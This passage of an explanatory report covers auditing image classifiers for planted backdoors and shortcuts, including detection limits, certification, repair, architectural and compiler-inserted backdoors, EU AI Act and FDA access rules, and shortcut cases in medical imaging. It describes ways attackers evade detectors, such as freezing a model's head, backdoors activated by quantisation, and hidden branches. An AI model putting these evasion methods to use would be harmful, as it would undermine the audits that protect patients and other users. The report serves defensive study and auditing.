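Even with the training set, an auditor might not be able to tell whether a feature was planted. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Their detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. This may be true of many attacks, but a watermark or a ruler could be the strongest feature in a dataset that nobody has tampered with.

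An auditor who finds a working trigger can report the patch, the affected classes and the success rate. To show that someone planted the trigger deliberately, the auditor needs other evidence, such as records of who changed the training labels. A client can still reject or repair the model without that evidence, because an attacker could exploit the trigger whether it was planted or accidental.

### When an audit finds nothing

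Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether any detector could recognise every backdoor. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether a developer trains a model on clean data or on data in which an attacker has replaced some of the samples. The detector receives the trained model and some additional clean samples, and must determine which data the developer used. Its risk is the probability of a wrong answer, so random guessing has a risk of ½.

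A universal detector has to keep its risk below $\alpha$ for every possible clean distribution and every allowed attack. The attacker's samples must differ substantially from clean ones, since no detector could catch an attacker who changes nothing. The researchers measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They require a distance of at least $1-\beta$, so with $\beta=0.001$ the two distributions barely overlap.

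They then make the problem easier by giving the detector the whole training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. If this detector fails, so does one that has only the model and some clean samples, or only the model. When the number of possible samples $|\mathcal X|$ is large, the training set must contain at least roughly

$$N\gtrsim\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

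samples for a universal detector to be possible. If $|\mathcal X|$ is infinite, no finite training set is enough, and every detector does no better than guessing against some attack.

Suppose there are a million possible pictures, all equally likely in clean data, and an attacker draws every training picture from a secret 1% of them. An auditor who sees 20 of these pictures can't recognise any of them as suspicious, because each could appear in clean data. The only clue is a repeated picture. The chance of a repeat is about 2% for the attacker's data and 0.02% for clean data, so the auditor will usually see no repeats and can do little better than guess whether the data is clean.

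For a risk of 10% and $\beta=0.001$, the bound is about $10^{116}$ training samples for black-and-white handwritten digits and $10^{181{,}252}$ for ImageNet. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is about ten. The bounds for images are so large because $|\mathcal X|$ counts every possible arrangement of pixels, including static that no camera would produce.

The theorem means that every detector can be defeated by some attack, but the attack may differ between detectors. Under the theorem's definition, a model is backdoored if training data was replaced, even if the model has no working trigger. In the example with a million pictures, the attacker doesn't plant a trigger. Some of the attacks that make universal detection impossible may therefore be harmless.

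Pichler and colleagues give an example of a harmful change that a known detector misses. The data are points on a plane in two classes, and the detector checks how the points are distributed along one direction. The attacker shifts half of the 150 points and switches their labels in a way that preserves this distribution. The classifier's boundary moves, but the detector finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

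The theorem doesn't rule out detection when the set of possible samples is small, when clean and altered samples never overlap, or when the detector makes assumptions about the data or the attack. But the positive results in the first two cases are for a detector that has the training set and knows the clean distribution, so they don't show that an auditor with only the model could succeed.

Practical detectors rely on assumptions about the attack. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, and the main version of HTell assumes that the head favours one class. A clean result is therefore evidence against the kinds of backdoor the detector can find, but little evidence against others.

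*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can find, even with full access to the model.

### Whether real attackers are that capable

These results allow for attackers who design a backdoor to evade detection, but many real attackers might just copy a published method. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, and HTell's 99% detection rate on known attacks supports this. An audit that catches ordinary attacks is useful even if it can't catch every attack.

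But a particular detector can be easy to evade. When attackers froze the head, HTell caught only 5% of the backdoored road-sign models, and the trigger still worked. If one in ten backdoored models were made this way and HTell caught 99% of the rest, it would miss about 10% of all backdoors instead of 1%. Nobody knows the real share of models made this way, and it could rise once people start using the detector. Pichler and colleagues therefore recommend testing detectors against attackers who know how they work.

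In the preprint *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim that a guarantee similar to the cryptographic ones holds for standard image classifiers, even when the inspector can read all the parameters. This weakens another possible objection, that the cryptographic results apply only to simplified networks.

These results are less of an obstacle to finding accidental shortcuts, because no attacker is trying to hide the cue, but a failed search still doesn't rule out a shortcut.

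### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If an auditor can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, treating every model as if it had one might seem safer. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this precaution to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

One example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two answers. For 7 + 5 modulo 100 with $u=62$, the program should return 69 and 43, and then 12. If errors are independent, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

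Goldwasser and colleagues extend this approach to some machine-learning problems. For a model that predicts a number, one version works when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. It queries the model at random points on a line through an input the attacker may have targeted, then extrapolates to get a reliable answer for that input. Each point on its own is a typical random input, so an accurate model is likely to answer correctly there. Repeating the procedure and taking the median limits the effect of the remaining errors.

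This method doesn't need the model's weights or any labelled examples, apart from those used to check its accuracy, but it does need the true answers to have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be removed when the true answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. They also show that without such structure, removal can be as hard as training a new model. The correct label of a skin photograph is almost certainly not close to a linear function of its pixels, so the linear result doesn't give a way to clean a melanoma classifier.

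The guarantee also wouldn't necessarily rule out a shortcut. By one of the researchers' standards, a model is clean if it matches the result of honest training, and an honestly trained skin classifier may still rely on rulers in the images.

Practical repair methods work on ordinary image classifiers but lack such proofs. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) presents a method tested against 14 attacks. The paper states that the method has no theoretical guarantee of removing a backdoor and that safety-critical uses need provable defences.

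A low attack success rate after a repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone either. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that traces of the backdoor can survive and that an attacker may be able to reactivate it. Reese and colleagues also call complete removal an unsolved problem. Repair can still reduce the risk, especially from an attacker who only tries the original trigger.

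### Certifying that small triggers are absent

Certification limits the claim to backdoors with certain properties, then proves that a detector will catch them. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, present a detector of this kind:

1. Choose one correctly classified image from each class, and make many copies with random noise added.
2. Record how often the model assigns the noisy copies of each image to each class.
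3. Average these shares over the chosen images, and take the largest as the model's score.
4. Train several clean models on a small set of clean images, and compute their scores in the same way.
5. Flag the suspect model if its score is unusually high compared with theirs.

In a backdoored model, a small trigger that survives noise lies close to the original image, so some of the noisy copies fall into the target class. The detector is certain to flag the model if

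$$\Delta<\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-s)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance between a chosen image and its version with the trigger, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The threshold $s$ comes from the clean models' scores. The trigger's robustness, $\pi$, is the lowest probability, over the chosen images, that the trigger still works after the noise is added. With $\sigma=0.5$, $s=0.3$ and $\pi=0.95$, the detector will flag any trigger with $\Delta$ below 1.08. If $\pi$ is 0.8, the limit falls to 0.68.

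If the detector doesn't flag a model, the auditor can therefore rule out a single trigger this small and this robust. The table shows the results for triggers with a distance of at most 0.75 and an attack success rate above 90%. "Guaranteed" is the share that met the condition that guarantees detection.

| Dataset | Detected | Guaranteed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
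| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The certificate doesn't cover models with several triggers or target classes. It also needs clean images for the noise test and for training the comparison models, so an auditor who has none can't use it.

The size limit excludes many visible triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding a white square of 16 pixels to a mid-grey colour picture changes it by a distance of about 3.5, far above the 0.75 in these tests. Stronger noise would raise the limit in the formula, but it could also make clean models assign most noisy pictures to one class, which would raise $s$ and lower the limit.

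## Access to the data, the model file and the running system

CBD's certificate requires clean images, Neural Cleanse requires both clean images and the model's weights, and HTell has to feed numbers directly into the model's head. An auditor's access to any of these usually depends on a contract or a law.

Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations buy, download or fine-tune someone else's model and can see little or none of the original training data. These organisations often have the model file but no images. By contrast, official assessors under the EU's AI Act can ask for the data early on but get the weights only as a last resort.

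### Duties on bias and poisoning

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as biometrics or critical infrastructure (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

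Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test sets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. This seems to cover more than disparities between groups. Surgical ink that causes false alarms could count as a bias affecting health even if it affected every group of patients equally. But the duty concerns the data sets, and a provider that finds rulers in many of the melanoma pictures still has to inspect the model to find out whether it uses them.

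Measuring a group disparity requires knowing who belongs to which group, and ethnicity is one of the special categories of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. The Omnibus moved the permission to use such data for bias detection into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers of other systems. The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and no other party may receive or access the data, with no exception for auditors. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on the provider's own disparity figures or find another legal basis for collecting data.

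The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). A downloaded backbone with a backdoor would be an example of model poisoning. The article doesn't specify a detection rate or method, though it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. It also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which fits a poisoned download better than a provider who plants a backdoor in its own product.

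The robustness requirement could apply to shortcuts too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers who study robustness try to limit undesired changes in a model's outputs in real use, whether or not an attacker causes them.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15 but postponed both duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The table gives the new dates. It also shows who assesses each kind of system, based on the Omnibus and the European Commission's text of *Article 43*. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.

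| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, education and employment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

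For most of the uses in Annex III, no outside assessor has to examine the system before it goes on the market. The provider has all the access an auditor could want, but also an interest in passing the assessment. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess these systems.

A system put on the market before the relevant date has to meet the requirements only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

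### Data first, weights last

The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* sets out what a notified body can get from a provider and when. The last column gives examples of what each kind of access allows.

| Access | Condition | Inspection this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Part of every application | Check how the provider trained and tested the model |
| Training, validation and test sets | Where relevant, and only as far as the assessment needs | Search for poisoned samples and misleading cues |
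| More evidence or tests from the provider | Where needed for a proper assessment | Ask for results on pictures with and without a suspected cue |
| The notified body's own tests | If the provider's tests are not satisfactory | Search for a trigger with queries |
| The trained model and its parameters | On a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient | Compute heatmaps, run Neural Cleanse or analyse the weights |

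This order works reasonably well for shortcuts. An assessor who sees the training pictures can notice that rulers or ink appear with one diagnosis, then ask the provider to test the model on pictures with and without them. If the data fail the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, so suppressing the cue in the finished model would not be enough.

The order is less suitable for backdoors because a dishonest supplier can hand over a clean training set with a backdoored model, and tests on clean images won't activate the trigger. A notified body could give this as its reason for requesting the weights. But the provider could reply that a query-only search such as DeBackdoor is another reasonable means. Annex VII doesn't specify how much searching is enough, how many queries a notified body may make, or whether the answers must include class scores. DeBackdoor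 needs those scores and at least 320,000 model runs per class.

Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, adds that assessors may need independent, well-documented data sets for additional testing. These would especially help assessors find shortcuts, which tests on the provider's own data usually miss.

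Under the Omnibus, a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts components released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A provider who builds a classifier on an exempt backbone may therefore have no right to the backbone's training data, and may only be able to inspect the backbone without it.

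### Whether auditors should get the weights

Research on vision models only partly supports the claim in the title of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024). DeBackdoor uses only queries, yet it caught more of the backdoors in its tests than Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients. An auditor who knows which family of trigger to look for and can make millions of queries may not need the weights to find the trigger.

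The weights matter more for explaining a result. Most heatmaps need them, and so do concept tests. With the weights, the auditor can also change the model and observe the effect, as Karayalçin and colleagues did when they removed a backdoor's direction from their vision transformers. Such an experiment is much stronger evidence about the mechanism than any list of the model's answers.

An auditor who has the file also knows which model they tested. If the supplier runs the model behind an interface, the auditor can't tell whether customers will get the same model. A dishonest supplier could recognise the auditor's account, or an unusual stream of queries, and answer from a clean copy.

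Suppliers can object to handing over the weights on three grounds:

- **Trade secrecy.** Anyone who copies the weights has a working copy of the product, and the supplier may never learn of it. Annex VII makes access to them subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.
- **Privacy.** Training sets can contain patients' scans or people's faces. The weights can also reveal information about the training pictures, so withholding the pictures doesn't remove the risk completely.
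- **Security.** An attacker with the weights can compute gradients and use them to search for inputs that fool the model. Since even models that nobody attacked can have natural triggers, a leak from the auditor's computer could help somebody exploit the weaknesses that the audit was meant to find.

These are good reasons not to let copies leave the supplier, but weaker reasons to refuse an inspection. Auditors could run their software on the supplier's machines and take away only the results. Annex VII already provides for remote access to data sets and gives notified bodies access to the premises where the provider develops and tests the system. Auditors would still have to check that the supplier had loaded the right model.

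A supplier could also release only part of the model. HTell, for example, needs little more than the head. In a ResNet18 with 43 classes, the head has about 22,000 of the roughly 11 million parameters and is of little use to a competitor on its own. But the less of the model the auditor sees, the easier it is for an attacker to hide a backdoor in the rest. An attacker who expects the auditor to inspect only the head can freeze it while planting the backdoor.

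### From the inspected file to the running system

An auditor who has all the weights may still not have inspected the model that people will use. Engineers often change a model before it runs in a camera or a clinic, for example by fine-tuning it on local images, pruning it, quantising it, compiling it for a particular chip or surrounding it with other software. Each step can change the model's behaviour or the signal a detector measures.

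A model can pick up a backdoor or a shortcut from the pictures used to fine-tune it, and fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove an old one. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so thresholds an auditor calibrated on models before fine-tuning may no longer fit.

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, which can turn small differences between models into large ones. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 weighted inputs, all equal to 1. If every weight is 0.24, the total is 24, and if every weight is 0.26, the total is 26. Rounding the weights to the nearest multiple of 0.5 changes these totals to 0 and 50. Real quantisation uses much finer steps and usually preserves accuracy, but an attacker who knows the rounding rule could choose weights that activate a backdoor only after rounding. An audit of the original file would then test a different model from the one in use.

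The surrounding software controls which pixels reach the model and how its scores are used. It can make the system safer than the model alone. For example, cropping surgical ink out of every picture would prevent most of the false alarms that ink causes in the melanoma classifier. The software can also make the system worse, for example by applying a different threshold from the one used in the audit. An attacker could put the backdoor in this software, with a few lines of code that detect a pattern and replace the model's answer, and no analysis of the weights would find it.

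### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also build a backdoor into the model's architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that uses the weights. The simplest kind adds a hidden branch to the network, so that the logits become

$$z'=z+g(x)\,v$$

Here $z$ holds the ordinary logits, $v$ is a fixed list of numbers that strongly favours the attacker's class, and $g(x)$ is a fixed function that equals 1 if the image $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. On clean images, the extra term is zero and the model behaves normally. Retraining changes the weights that produce $z$, but not $g$ or $v$.

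*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues replaced all of a model's weights with random ones and retrained it on clean ImageNet pictures. The attack success rate of the architectural backdoor was still 96.2%, while that of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 2% after the same treatment.

Most of the detectors covered so far would have trouble with the hidden branch. The weights look ordinary because the backdoor isn't in them. Trigger inversion follows a gradient to find the trigger, but $g$ stays at zero for pictures without the trigger, so the gradient doesn't point towards it. Childress and colleagues report that trigger inversion and weight pruning rarely work against backdoors in the architecture.

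An auditor can instead compare the network's operations with the published design. In a standard ResNet18, an extra branch that leads straight to the output would be suspicious. This comparison is harder when software designed the architecture automatically, because there may be no published version. It is also harder when the attacker spreads the logic over several layers that each look harmless. In a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed such a branch.

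A compiler can add a backdoor to a model after its architecture has been checked. ImpNet, an attack described in a survey by Childress and colleagues, inserts a trigger detector while the compiler converts the model into instructions for a chip. The original file contains no backdoor, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change. According to the survey, nobody can reconstruct the trigger without reverse-engineering the compiled program.

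It is unclear how often attackers use these methods. Protect AI, a security company, scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Some of the findings were branches that resemble architectural backdoors, including one in a public file named SoccerTwos. Childress and colleagues treat these branches as suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis has shown that a trigger can activate them.

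### Checking the system that people use

A customer can use a cryptographic signature to check whether they have the file that the auditor inspected. The auditor computes a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the file. A signature doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors, since a supplier can also sign a backdoored file. Quantising or compiling the model changes the file, so the signature no longer matches even when the changes are harmless, and each converted version needs its own inspection and signature.

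A useful provenance record would list the training data, the pre-trained model, the training code, the compiler and everyone who changed any of them. If the auditor finds a trigger, the record can help trace where it came from. To show why the software matters as well as the model, Childress and colleagues cite a hijacked software dependency in test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in 2022, and models containing malware on Hugging Face in 2024. But a dishonest supplier can write a false record, so the auditor has to check at least some entries independently, for instance by compiling the inspected model again and comparing the result with the delivered version.

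The auditor can also test the deployed version by running the same pictures through it and the inspected file. If the answers agree on 3,000 random pictures, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would differ on fewer than 0.1% of similar pictures. This would catch a wrong threshold or a badly quantised model, but not a backdoor that a compiler had added, because none of the pictures would contain the trigger. The test is more informative if it includes every trigger and cue that the audit found. A query-only search on the deployed version could look for new triggers and cues, but it would miss a trigger like ImpNet's.

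Monitoring a system in use can reveal changes that its testers did not anticipate. At the clinic that inks 30% of benign lesions, ink adds 120 false alarms per 1,000 benign lesions. If the false alarm rate without ink is 16%, the clinic would expect about 160 per 1,000 but get 280. Chance would rarely move the count by more than about 25, so the difference would be obvious once doctors had confirmed the diagnoses. A trigger that an attacker uses once in a million pictures would not noticeably change these counts.

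Runtime filtering targets these rare cases by checking each input for signs of a trigger before the model's answer takes effect. Reese and colleagues, who ran a large research programme, recommend combining it with careful data sourcing, provenance checks, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. Their recommendation is not based on a measured result for the combination. The AI Act also requires a monitoring plan for high-risk systems after they go on sale, and the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

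Updates can make an earlier audit irrelevant. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under the full Annex VII procedure, a provider must also report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. The Omnibus doesn't extend this reporting rule to products such as medical devices, but it extends the rule on periodic audits, in which the notified body may run additional tests. Between audits, the assessor depends largely on the provider to recognise that a change matters. A provider might see a new compiler version as routine maintenance, although it could alter the running model.

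Systems that keep learning are harder to re-audit. Under Article 43, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it and documented it in the first assessment. A skin classifier that learns from a clinic's new pictures could start relying on that clinic's ink marks. No provider would have planned that change, but nobody would know to request a new assessment without inspecting the updated model.

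## Medical imaging, road vehicles, identity checks and defence

Hospitals, carmakers, border agencies and armies all use vision models, but they hold different image data and answer to different authorities, so an audit that is easy for one may not be feasible for another.

None of these fields has a publicly documented case of a planted backdoor in a deployed vision product. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues reported that nobody was yet seeing hidden triggers outside research. Tests of TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare, because the detectors miss many kinds of backdoor and a scan of public repositories doesn't cover the models inside cars or hospital scanners.

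Attackers have had easier options so far, such as putting ordinary malware in models on public sites. Reese and colleagues cite news reports about an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing the code. They also describe a way to poison training images without breaking into any system. Large image collections are sometimes spread over many web domains, some of which expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can then serve altered images to developers who still download from it. Security researchers have argued that this is practical, but it is not known to have produced a backdoored vision product.

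Shortcuts and group disparities are better documented, and researchers have found both in products on the market.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A model trained on both collections can therefore do well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

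To see how well, suppose a model ignores the lungs and labels every Mount Sinai picture as pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 42,396 pictures and the NIH 112,120, so this model would catch 92% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flag 20% of the other pictures. For a detector that gives only two possible scores,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{2}=\frac{1+0.92-0.20}{2}=0.86$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they sorted their pictures by hospital alone.

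The researchers trained a network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the test pictures from these two sources. Their pneumonia model, trained on both, had an AUC of 0.931 on new pictures from the same hospitals and 0.815 on pictures from a third system in Indiana. The model may have used a shortcut, but differences between the patients could also explain the drop. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers resampled the training pictures so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. The tenfold difference raised the model's score on new pictures from the same hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

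A model can recognise which hospital an image came from in many ways. Each hospital has its own scanners and image processing, and technicians place lettered metal markers beside the patient. The letter-detecting neuron that DORA found in a network fine-tuned on chest X-rays could respond to these markers.

The training data for the first COVID-19 classifiers made shortcuts even easier to learn. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied models trained on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the two sources predicted the disease. The models were very accurate on new X-rays from the same sources and much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps and generated images indicated that the models relied on text markers and the edges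 of the image as well as the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut, because the same cue may work there too. For example, if both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable scanners will look accurate at both.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists dementia as another diagnosis for which models have relied on irrelevant cues such as image quality. All of these were research models. The skin classifier that depended on surgical ink is a stronger case because it was approved for the European market, although the evidence comes from a set of test pictures rather than from patients it misdiagnosed.

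Backdoors in medical imaging remain laboratory demonstrations. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2020) planted one in a chest X-ray classifier using a three-by-three-pixel trigger. The trigger worked almost perfectly, and the model still performed well on clean images. Heatmaps could reveal the trigger, but only on images that contained it.

### Patients whom the models miss

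Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for group disparities in about 700,000 chest X-rays from three public US collections. Their study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, measures how often a model gives a sick patient a clean bill of health. For a group $g$, the underdiagnosis rate is

$$U_g=P(\text{model reports no finding}\mid\text{patient has a finding, group } g)$$

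The rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was higher still for some combinations of these groups, such as Black women.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) questioned how much of this gap comes from the models, because the groups in these collections can differ in how common each disease is and how reliable the labels are. If software wrongly records a finding for many healthy patients in one group, a correct model will appear to underdiagnose that group. To settle the question, an auditor would need diagnoses confirmed in the same way for every group.

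Later studies found similar disparities in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested models trained on both X-rays and text, using five datasets from around the world. The models missed disease in women and Black patients more often than board-certified radiologists did, and most often in Black women. This comparison makes it harder to attribute the disparities to the patients' condition alone, though it doesn't remove every problem with the labels.

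*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) tested whether developers can fix fairness gaps before they ship a model. Removing demographic shortcuts closed the gaps on data like the training data, but at other hospitals, the models that had been fairest on the original data were often no longer the fairest. A hospital therefore can't rely on fairness figures that a supplier measured elsewhere.

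### What the FDA asks manufacturers to test

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold, loosened its rules for some software that supports doctors' decisions. Software that analyses medical images can't use the legal exemption for such tools, so the FDA still regulates image classifiers (Mondaq, *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health*, 2026).

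The agency's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, covers shortcuts in some detail. The FDA warns that models can learn features of a particular scanner or clinic, and it uses rulers in melanoma pictures as an example. It also notes that such a cue is hard to spot if the validation pictures contain it too. Several of its recommendations could expose a shortcut:

- Test pictures should generally come from different sites than the training pictures, and developers should not have access to them.
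- One site is generally not enough. Three or more in different parts of the country may be appropriate.
- Manufacturers should report results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and also by clinic and equipment, such as the brand of camera.

Reporting results separately for each type of scanner would have helped with the pneumonia models. If nearly all of a model's correct alarms come from one type, somebody should check whether the model is recognising the scanner rather than the disease. The proportions of sick and healthy patients scanned on each type also matter, so the manufacturer should compare error rates within each type.

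The recommendation on subgroups is weaker than it looks, because a study needs enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. If a study includes 20 melanomas on dark skin and the model catches 18 of them, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so the study could easily miss a serious disparity.

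The draft's cybersecurity section is the part relevant to backdoors. It lists data poisoning among the risks that makers of certain devices should address, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that the FDA is asking many more questions about such risks, even for products that never connect to the internet. This is the firm's impression from its own cases, not a count. A manufacturer might also answer a question about data poisoning without scanning the finished model, by providing records of where the training pictures came from. Those records would not show whether a downloaded backbone contains a backdoor.

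The recommendations are not binding, and the draft is marked as not for implementation. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it has since become a top priority for fiscal 2027. Manufacturers were therefore still working from the draft in early October 2026.

The agency is also considering how to regulate generative AI, which could include models that write reports from scans, and published a discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper sets no current expectations. One idea in the discussion paper is that manufacturers might have to monitor both their product and the foundation model under it, which is relevant to inherited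 backdoors and shortcuts.

Approval also doesn't guarantee that a device will keep working as tested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally wants a further submission for changes. But performance can change even if the model stays the same. The FDA suggests that manufacturers monitor shifts in the patient population and in how common a disease is, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market because they resemble an existing one.

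### Patient privacy and local counts

Hospitals have the images that an auditor needs most, along with confirmed diagnoses, but they can't freely share them. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) lists the permissions that a company has to check before using such data, including patients' consent, authorisations under the US health privacy law HIPAA, and contracts with hospitals. Under HIPAA, a hospital can make records anonymous either by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying somebody is very small or by removing a fixed list of identifiers. Even then, a contract may forbid the auditor's intended use.

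Model-only inspection avoids most of this. An auditor can scan a pneumonia classifier for a favoured class, or generate images that activate its neurons, without seeing any patient's X-ray. The hospital where the model will run doesn't have to release any data.

The scan can't replace local measurement, though. The number of false alarms from ink depends on how often a clinic uses it, and the prevalence of the disease matters just as much. Suppose a pneumonia classifier catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients at every hospital. At a hospital where 34.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, as at Mount Sinai, 82% of its alarms would be correct. At a hospital where 1.2% do, as in the NIH collection, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct, and doctors might start to ignore them.

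A hospital can measure these quantities without sending any pictures out. If the auditor suspects that ink affects the classifier, a nurse could look through 1,000 recent lesion pictures and count how many contain it, which would give an estimate within about three percentage points of the true share. Measuring the effect on errors takes more work, because the hospital has to run the classifier on old pictures and compare its outputs with confirmed diagnoses, separately for each group of patients. The hospital can do this on site and send the auditor only the totals.

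The two kinds of inspection complement each other in medicine. The model-only scan produces a short list of cues to look for, and the hospital finds out which of them matter at its site. The list may be incomplete, so the hospital should also compare error rates between scanners, departments and groups of patients, even if the scan finds nothing.

### Signs and lanes

The evidence for backdoors in road vehicles comes from experiments. The BadNets road test consisted of one photograph of a stop sign. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) poisoned the training data of several lane detectors and tested the detectors on public driving data and on real vehicles. Common objects, such as traffic cones, could then make the detectors report the wrong lane. In some cases, following that lane would have taken the vehicle off the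 road or into oncoming traffic.

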